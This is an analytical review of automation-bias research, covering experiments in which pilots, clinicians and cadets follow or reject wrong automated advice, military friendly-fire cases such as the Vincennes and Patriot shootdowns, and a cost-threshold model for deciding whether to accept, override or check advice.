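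Different measures of checking can also conflict. In a personnel-selection experiment, *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system while the researchers logged their time, clicks and pages visited. On one level of the display, participants who had learned that the system could make errors spent an average of 121 seconds in the first task, compared with 234 seconds for those given only general information. Yet they clicked more on that level (33 times against 28) and spent longer on its detail pages (74 seconds against 48). The time on the main pages alone would have implied that the warning made people careless. Individuals varied widely within each group, so even the combined figures are only suggestive.

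*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends recording follow-up questions and clicks on sources alongside the usual measures of whether people accept right and wrong answers. Users who rely heavily on the answers but rarely check them may be overrelying even when those measures look good, since a user who accepts everything unchecked scores well as long as the answers are right.

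## When the advice is wrong: experiments with pilots and doctors

Qualified pilots and doctors follow wrong advice too, as the engineering and medical students did in the plant and prescribing experiments. How often they do so depends on how the experimenters present the advice, and the figures mean little unless you know what they are compared with.

### Flight simulators

Skitka's flying task, in which students missed events that their aid did not announce, also included wrong directives. Six of the aid's directives, or about 6%, contradicted the gauges or the map. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%, although all of them remembered that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 39 students in the analysis, nine followed all six and one followed none. These errors have no baseline, because students without an aid received no directives.

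Students who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it often gave wrong directives followed fewer (−0.44). They answered these questions after the task, so students who had caught more errors may have had more reason to distrust the aid.

The same researchers tested pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flights, the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The pilots had heard before the flight that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The magazine does not give the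 number of pilots.

Mosier (2009) recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that some pilots justified the shutdown by "remembering" several indicators that had confirmed the fire, none of which had been present. The students who recalled a normal nitrogen flow in the plant experiment made a similar mistake. The pilots may have misread the displays at the time or filled in the missing evidence later.

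Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75% of crews shut down an engine when their equipment sensed faults automatically, compared with 25% of pilots who worked from paper checklists. The magazine treats the shutdowns as errors. If that is right, the automated equipment led to many shutdowns that pilots would have avoided with paper checklists.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more careful by holding some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more often and make fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and it does not show that feeling accountable causes pilots to check, because conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

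Working in pairs did not help either. Skitka had 48 students fly the simulator alone and 96 fly it in pairs, again with six wrong directives. Both students in a pair watched the displays, but only one operated the controls while the other worked through multiplication problems. Across both groups, participants followed an average of 3.25 wrong directives. The multiplication may have made the second student less effective as a check, although a real co-pilot has other work too. A related simulation with professional two-person crews also found automation bias, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

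Students who had received a lesson on commission and omission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those with the normal training. Students who had only been told that they must verify every directive did not do significantly better than those with the normal training.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. All of the first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

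| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its readers only on those cases would conclude that experience hardly matters. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was, which could send healthy women for further tests.

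The radiologists never rated mammograms without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The gap between the columns may therefore reflect both right suggestions raising the scores in one column and wrong suggestions lowering them in the other. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, some of the gap is unrelated to the advice.

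The order of the cases gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. For someone who starts with no opinion, Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that the next suggestion is right at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. For the remaining 40 mammograms, only 70% of the suggestions were right. A system with 70% accuracy throughout would get the first ten right less than 3% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how radiologists behave when a system they have learned to trust becomes much less accurate. That can happen in a hospital, for example after it replaces its scanners, but it is not the usual situation.

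Wrong suggestions were also far more common than in clinical use. Suppose one suggestion in 50 were wrong and inexperienced readers followed it as often as they did here. Their overall accuracy would be 1.2 percentage points lower than with a system that was always right, compared with 18 points lower at the experiment's rate of 12 in 40. But readers might follow wrong suggestions more often if they rarely saw an error and so trusted the system more, or less often if they had a real patient and so looked harder.

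*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two later studies that help fill these gaps. In one, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' eyes also rested on the images less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer. The readers' misses were omission errors. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, but because the readers also examined the cases without AI, this study gives better evidence that the AI's mistakes caused theirs.

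The other study was a Swedish trial of AI in routine screening, with 105,934 women. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because an aid that sometimes misleads people can still improve their results overall, as it did for Skitka's students.

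### Doctors who had trained in the use of AI

A radiologist can compare a suggestion with the image, but a doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis may have to redo most of the reasoning to check the answer. In a randomised trial published in 2026 and described by Sánchez, Qazi and colleagues tested whether 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy could cope with this difficulty. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. Half were given the model's original suggestions. For the others, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

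Physicians who received the erroneous suggestions reasoned less accurately, though Sánchez does not say by how much. The course did not fully protect them, but it may have helped. The trial could not test this because it included no untrained physicians. All the physicians used the model, so the groups may have differed partly because the correct suggestions helped those who received them. Sánchez, whose search ran until August 2026, found no other trial with physicians trained in AI.

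### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The estimate matters because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants first judged 20 images without the AI. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with predictions from a working AI system, which also marked the cells it had detected. About half of its predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

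To count automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of genetic test requires. They counted cases in which a participant first put the image on the correct side of the threshold, then switched to the wrong side after the AI put it there. This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, participants switched from the wrong side to the correct one with the AI's help.

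The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so it is not comparable with the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed. A comparable figure would be the 38 errors divided by the number of times a participant was initially right and the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 might also have happened without AI, because a pathologist who estimates 23% one week may estimate 27% two weeks later. The study had no group that judged the images twice without AI.

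The AI nevertheless reduced the average error. Without a time limit, participants' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points before they saw its predictions and 11.7 points afterwards. The average error can fall even as more estimates end up on the wrong side of a threshold, because an estimate can improve a lot without crossing the threshold, while a small change near it can alter the result of a test. Evaluators should therefore measure errors at the point where a decision changes.

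Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, which is the tendency of a number that someone has seen to pull her own estimate towards it. They modelled each final estimate as a mixture:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × AI prediction

A weight *w* of 0 means that the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means that she copied it. Fitted to all the assessments, the model had a weight of 0.55 on the participant's own estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. With *w* at 0.44, a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would end up at about 29%, crossing the threshold even though she moved less than halfway toward the AI's prediction.

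### Experience, workload and time pressure

In both image-reading studies, experience reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not remove it. The pathology study grouped pathologists into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and each step up was associated with a drop of 0.06 in a reliance score that runs from 0 to 1. That score includes reliance on right advice, so a lower score could mean that experienced pathologists were better at spotting errors or that they relied less on all advice. In the mammography study, however, very experienced radiologists did slightly better than the others with right suggestions and much better with wrong ones, so they must have been telling the two apart.

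Expertise can also mislead, because experienced pilots may see what they expect to see, as Mosier suggests, citing the imagined fire indicators. A pilot who knows what an engine fire usually looks like on the displays may fill in the missing signs from memory, whereas a radiologist's experience bears directly on what she is looking at.

Confidence is a poor predictor of who will resist wrong advice. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. Their average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when they had the AI's advice.

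These experiments don't show whether a heavier workload makes the bias worse, because none of them varied workload by itself. Wrong advice misled both Skitka's students, who had a continuous joystick task, and the radiologists and pathologists, who examined one image at a time.

The pathologists judged half of the images against a 10-second countdown. The AI overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this gap as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the errors varied widely within each set of 19 cases, and chance could easily have produced it. There is better evidence that the pathologists relied on the AI more under time pressure. Their average reliance score rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically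 significant change.

Pilots also check less when they are short of time. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes, pilots normally took longer over a diagnosis and checked more information when indicators conflicted. When they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Experiments on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which reliance rose and another, by Rieger and Manzey, in which it fell. Time pressure may affect checking more consistently than it affects reliance. A countdown on a screen also differs from the pressure of a long list of waiting cases.

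### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A doctor who gives up a correct answer for the system's wrong one has made an error, but she may have had good reason. Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers, and the doctor alone is right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%. If their errors are independent, 100 cases divide as follows.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
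| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of them. If the doctor cannot tell which 18, she does best to follow the system every time. She then gets 90 cases right instead of 80, but abandons eight correct answers, so her rate of automation bias is 8% by the measure in the pathology study. The pathologists' rate was 7%, and an earlier review that Rosbach and colleagues cite found rates between 6% and 11% across medicine. Rates of this size do not show that anyone was biased, because a doctor who makes the best choice available to her can have one too.

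Comparing the answers that advice corrected with those it spoiled shows whether following it helped. The doctor in the example gains 18 correct answers and loses eight. The pathologists gained 29 and lost 38, so at the 25% threshold they would have done slightly better to keep their first answers in those cases. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the large gain that would justify deferring to the system.

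Anchoring can be reasonable too. If the errors of two estimates are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the typical size of the person's own errors and *a* that of the system's. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, close to what the pathologists gave the AI. If the system's errors are twice as large, the best weight falls to one fifth.

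The formula also shows why greater reliance on the AI under the countdown is not in itself evidence of bias. Without AI, the pathologists' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they had to hurry, while the AI's predictions stayed the same. Someone who sensibly gave the AI a weight of 0.48 without a time limit should therefore raise it to about 0.54 with one, which matches the change in the reliance score. The match may be a coincidence, since the person and the AI looked at the same image and may have made some of the same errors.

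Participants gave poor predictions less weight than good ones, as they should, but still shifted their own judgements towards the poor ones. To judge whether they shifted too far, a researcher would have to know how easily participants could have recognised a poor prediction from the cells that the AI had marked.

Skitka's flying task deals with the objection more directly. Because the students knew the instruments were always right, they could not reasonably have believed the aid over them. They could still have decided that looking was not worth the interruption to the joystick task. This defence is weak because they thought about 18% of the directives were wrong, and the instruments were on the same screen. However, the experiment did not specify how much either kind of error mattered.

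In a further experiment, Skitka gave 70 students both the computer's report and the gauge readings, so they did not have to look for either. The students read about a pilot who smells smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reports a fire in one engine, while the gauges show that the other is failing. Skitka stated how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. The students generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Another 69 students, given a similar scenario about a car, also showed no overall preference. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had probably failed to consult the gauges, rather than reading them and trusting the computer more. A written scenario cannot test what happens when people look at a reading without taking it in, as some of the plant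 operators did.

The pilots fell short of their own standard when they acted on the false fire warning. They had said on the questionnaire that a single message was not enough evidence to shut down an engine, so they had already rejected the argument that acting on one is justified because a real fire is far worse than a lost engine.

Researchers can also vary who the advice is said to come from. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice. The remedy may be the same either way, but a hospital would gain little by replacing the software with a human adviser who made the same errors.

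To separate bias from reasonable reliance, researchers need to have the same people judge comparable cases with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. Participants must know how reliable the advice is and have access to evidence that would expose an error. The researchers can then compare participants' results with those they would have got by always following the advice, never following it, or spending a known amount of time and effort checking it.

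Such a comparison can also show that people follow advice too rarely. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%. On these cases, physicians with access to the model would have done better to follow it more often.

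## When the advice is wrong: experiments and cases in military identification

Armed forces use automated advice to decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and people can die if an operator follows a wrong identification. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) turned this decision into a task that anyone could learn in a few minutes, and gave it to roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

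### Identifying an aircraft from three features

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed how to tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Participants practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft obscured.

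After most of these judgements, the participant received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was also described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or as "still undergoing testing". The participant could then keep her answer or change it. In about one round in nine, she received no advice and her first answer stood.

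The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is no more accurate than a coin toss, but the participants did not know this.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their "AI background", Horowitz and Kahn's index of how much people knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. The estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They argue that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people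 who know a lot can tell when to question it.

The descending part of the curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The rate of changed answers is a poor measure of automation bias because it includes people who corrected a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn have more direct evidence from an analysis of people who did badly during practice. In that group, about half of the changes that people with the least AI background made on an algorithm's advice were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. People with more background therefore seem to have been better at telling right advice from wrong, though they may have differed in other ways.

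Participants who had identified all five practice aircraft changed their answers in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it also measures skill, and a skilled participant has less reason to defer to anyone. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

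### Cadets and civilians

In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so checking the guide would not have exposed wrong advice. The overall rates above include these rounds. In the five easier rounds, participants could still match what they saw to the guide, so it served fully as reference data.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore used only the easier rounds for their main test. They ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

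| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, among rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. A separate statistical model, fitted only to the rounds with wrong advice, gave rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. These rates are about twice as high because about half of the advice was wrong, and they better show how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it.

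Even the higher figures probably understate how readily participants deferred to the AI. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following the advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Someone who had already mistaken an enemy for a friend, and then received the same wrong answer from the AI, was therefore not counted. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned about 11% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, and civilians about 35%.

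The rejection rates need even more caution. The researchers describe a test of cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals of 516 for cadets and 1,592 for civilians are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. If the totals do cover all these rounds, the cadets' 229 "rejections" include every case in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. At the cadets' practice accuracy of 77%, about 200 of the rejections would be such cases. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The similar rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore weak evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms.

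On the same reading of the totals, the cadets corrected about 29 mistakes by following right advice and introduced 20 by following wrong advice. The civilians corrected about 78 and introduced 143. The numbers of corrections are rough because they assume that exactly half of the advice was right. These figures suggest that the civilians would have done better to ignore the AI, and that the cadets did about as well as they would have without it.

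### What the comparison can show about training

Before receiving any advice, the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. Guessing would give 50%, so many of the civilians had probably not learned to use the guide. Someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser that is said to know more, so some of the difference may come from skill in reading the reference data.

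After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, the cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice. The practice score is a crude measure of skill because it covers only five aircraft, so adjusting for it may have removed only part of the influence of skill. The cadets scored much higher on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the other factors were in the model. The model allowed only for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so it could not have detected the curved relationship from the earlier study. The result is compatible with the idea that West Point's teaching about AI protects cadets, but it does not separate the effect of that teaching from the effects of their other training or of whatever led them to apply to a military academy.

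The surveys took place in 2022 and May 2025. The researchers reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of matching a tail to a picture, but people's willingness to take advice from an AI may have changed between the surveys. The civilians also came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets the course director invited, 236 volunteered, in return for a small amount of course credit.

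The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the tested and untested advisers were equally unreliable, so the cadets who responded to the description gained nothing. An officer who bases her trust on reports of testing needs some assurance that the testing took place under conditions like hers.

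The participants were also cadets, not serving operators. None had spent months at a console with a system that was nearly always right, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. Participants could not make omission errors, because they moved straight on when no advice came. The experiment therefore did not test whether an officer would notice a hostile aircraft that her system failed to report.

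### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

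Other accounts support only part of that description. According to EBSCO's summary of the incident, Aegis tentatively marked the airliner as a possible threat because it had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Aegis also detected the code from the airliner's transponder, a radio that replies automatically to a radar's query. This was a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft send. The crew could therefore have inferred from Aegis's data that the aircraft was an airliner, but neither account describes Aegis itself making that identification.

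The ship's equipment had also picked up a Mode II code, which only military aircraft send. It most likely came from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, but an operator attributed it to the aircraft that was taking off. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence accepted this. He knew that Iranian military aircraft sent both codes, so the civilian code did not rule out a fighter. His reasoning was sound if the military code came from the approaching aircraft, which he needed to verify.

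Rear Admiral Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the inquiry found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards the ship at a fighter's speed, and the captain ordered two missiles fired.

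The crew failed to take in correct reference data, much like the students in the plant experiment who opened the right readings and misremembered them, although no wrong diagnosis from a machine had misled the crew about the altitude. The error would count as rejecting right advice only if the screen had shown a correct identification. The distinction affects the remedy, because a display that made the climb obvious might stop a crew from reading a rising altitude as a falling one, but encouraging them to trust the system more would not.

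The air defence officer sought evidence independent of Aegis and the ship's radar by having a sailor check the published airline timetable. The sailor wrongly reported that no flight was listed. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the mistake partly to the darkness in the ship's combat information centre and a difference in time zones. The lights were also flickering as the ship's guns fired.

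A hurried search could easily miss a listed flight. Suppose the officer had thought the aircraft equally likely to be an airliner or a fighter, and that a search under those conditions would find a listed flight 70% of the time. By the formula for incomplete data, the chance of an airliner would still have been about 23% after the search found nothing. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic success rate for a search in the dark, the chance of an airliner would still be substantial.

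The crew also received no reply to their radio warnings, but this too proved little. In its case study, the U.S. Naval Institute points out that the airliner's captain might not have known the warnings were meant for him, even if he was listening to the right frequencies. The Navy later reported that only one transmission, from another American ship about 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough that he could not have taken it as meant for someone else.

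### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that classifies objects its radar detects and can fire missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its operators twice acted on wrong classifications. On 22 March a battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April another American crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, after the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

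*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two (18%) were mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft.

A classifier that seldom errs can still produce that rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. If Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 20,000 flights, there would still be two false missiles alongside nine real ones. An operator who knew that the software was almost always right about aircraft could easily trust its missile reports too much.

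Friendly aircraft carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder to answer coded queries from the battery, but the Tornado's failed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story, reports that Central Command's investigators concluded that this failure led to the misidentification. Caplin (2004), then a defence minister, told Parliament that the British inquiry had found the IFF failure to be one of several contributory factors. The immediate cause, he said, was that the battery misidentified the jet while following its own rules for self-defence.

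Neither a missile nor an aircraft with a faulty transponder would have answered the query, so the lack of a reply was no help in telling them apart. The missing reply was especially weak evidence because the military's coded IFF was known to be unreliable. The Defense Science Board found that this IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Tracks from other radars would have been a better check, but the board found that a battery's links to systems such as Aegis ships and airborne radar planes were inadequate, so it could be "very much alone".

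The battery's closest link was to its own headquarters, which did not help in the F/A-18 case. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery told its headquarters that it had identified a missile, and the headquarters also wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. If the headquarters had only the battery's data, its agreement provided almost no additional evidence that the track was a missile.

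The crews accepted wrong automated advice, so these were commission errors, but it is less clear whether they were signs of automation bias in the crews. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board considered this appropriate for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that the operators' training did not cover this. He quotes a description of the culture in Patriot units as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had also become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft because their training had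 focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

Hawley calls the result automation bias, but warns against laying too much blame on the operators, who did what they had been taught. Kahn and colleagues argue instead that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in a decision by the organisation, and the individual operator need not be biased. An investigator can test for this by asking whether a crew that followed its instructions perfectly would have made the same mistake. Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures when it fired, which suggests that another crew following them would have fired too.

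The Patriot record also limits what anyone can infer from West Point. Military training may have helped the cadets resist wrong advice, but the Patriot crews had it too. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for relying on routine drills at the expense of judgement. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended exercises that surprise the crew. That fits the plant experiment, in which people learned to catch the kind of failure they had already seen.

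Better equipment has not ended friendly fire on aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

### Accounts from operators of current targeting systems

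There is much less evidence about the people who use today's AI targeting software. The best-known description is an anecdote from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). It concerns an Army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of Maven, the software that US forces used before the Minab strike. She says he came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea of why the software had flagged them.

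The experiments make the story plausible, but it concerns one man, and Manson does not say how many of the suggestions were wrong. If nearly all were right, he would have accepted nearly all of them even after careful checks. Accepting a potential target also does not necessarily mean approving a strike, since other people may review it later. It is worrying that he could not see the reasons for the suggestions, because without them it would have been hard to know what to look up.

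Manson also reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, one person working around the clock would have 17 seconds to check each target, and 50 people would have about 14 minutes. The time for each check therefore depends on how many suggestions go forward and how many people review them. Kahn and colleagues cite an Army corps that used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Some of those 2,000 presumably moved data between systems, but others may have been able to notice mistakes.

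Reports conflict about how long operators had to decide on each suggestion from Lavender, a system that Israel used to identify suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports said that operators had only seconds. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect, citing later reporting in the Washington Post. They attribute Israel's use of the system to the level of confidence that its commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the risk of error came from both a threshold set in advance and what operators did at the screen.

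*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defence Secretary Hegseth giving senators the official American position that "humans make decisions". That can be true of an officer who examines fresh imagery for every target and of one who clicks through a list. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar objection from witnesses at a congressional hearing in September, who argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This was expert opinion, and testing it would require knowing how often operators of these systems accept suggestions that later prove wrong. Neither the Pentagon's assurances nor its critics' warnings include that figure.

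## Deciding whether to accept, override or hold

Even a careful check rarely settles a question completely, but it gives the operator a new estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. The chance of error at which she should stop accepting the advice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *A* the cost of acting on wrong advice and *R* the cost of rejecting right advice. Correct decisions cost nothing on this scale. Accepting then costs *p* × *A* on average, and rejecting costs (1 − *p*) × *R*. Accepting is cheaper when

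*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose acting on wrong advice is 20 times as bad as rejecting right advice, with *A* = 100 and *R* = 5. The limit is then 5/105, or about 4.8%. The table applies this limit to the earlier example of a system that is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. The operator can check the system's advice against either an independent source or one that shares 30 of the 50 errors.

| What the operator knows | Chance the advice is wrong | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of rejecting | Cheaper choice |
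|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has not checked | 5% | 5.0 | 4.75 | Reject, by a small margin |
| The independent source confirms the advice | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.0 | Accept |
| The partly shared source confirms it | 3.3% | 3.3 | 4.8 | Accept |
| The independent source contradicts it | 70% | 70 | 1.5 | Override |

When the partly shared source contradicts the advice, the advice is wrong in 18 of 37 cases. The operator should override it in all 37, even though 19 of those overrides will reject correct advice, because stopping an error prevents 20 times as much harm as a mistaken override causes. A mistaken override may therefore have been a good decision. If the two mistakes were equally bad, she should override only when the advice was more than 50% likely to be wrong, so she should accept it in all 37 cases.

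### What a check is worth

Without a check, the operator does best to reject every recommendation, at an average cost of 4.75 per case. With the independent source, she accepts the recommendations it confirms and overrides the rest. In 1,000 cases, she then acts on 5 wrong recommendations and rejects 19 right ones, for a total cost of 595, or about 0.6 per case. With the partly shared source, she acts on 32 wrong recommendations and rejects 19 right ones, at an average cost of about 3.3 per case.

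The independent check is therefore worth about 4.15 per case and the partly shared one about 1.45. If the time and effort of a lookup are valued at 2, only the independent check is worth making. Relying on a source that shares all the system's errors would lead to a loss of about 5.1 per case, which is more than the loss from not checking.

A check is most valuable when the operator is close to the limit, because its result can then easily change her decision in either direction. If the system were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, accepting everything would cost 0.5 per case, and the independent check would reduce that to about 0.15. The check would still be worthwhile if it cost less than 0.35, but it would be worth only a twelfth as much as before.

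### When to hold

Holding a recommendation allows time to get better information, but it delays the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a medical paper on when to order tests, sets two limits for the chance of disease. The doctor withholds treatment without testing if the chance is below the lower limit, treats without testing if it is above the upper limit, and tests before deciding if it is between the two.

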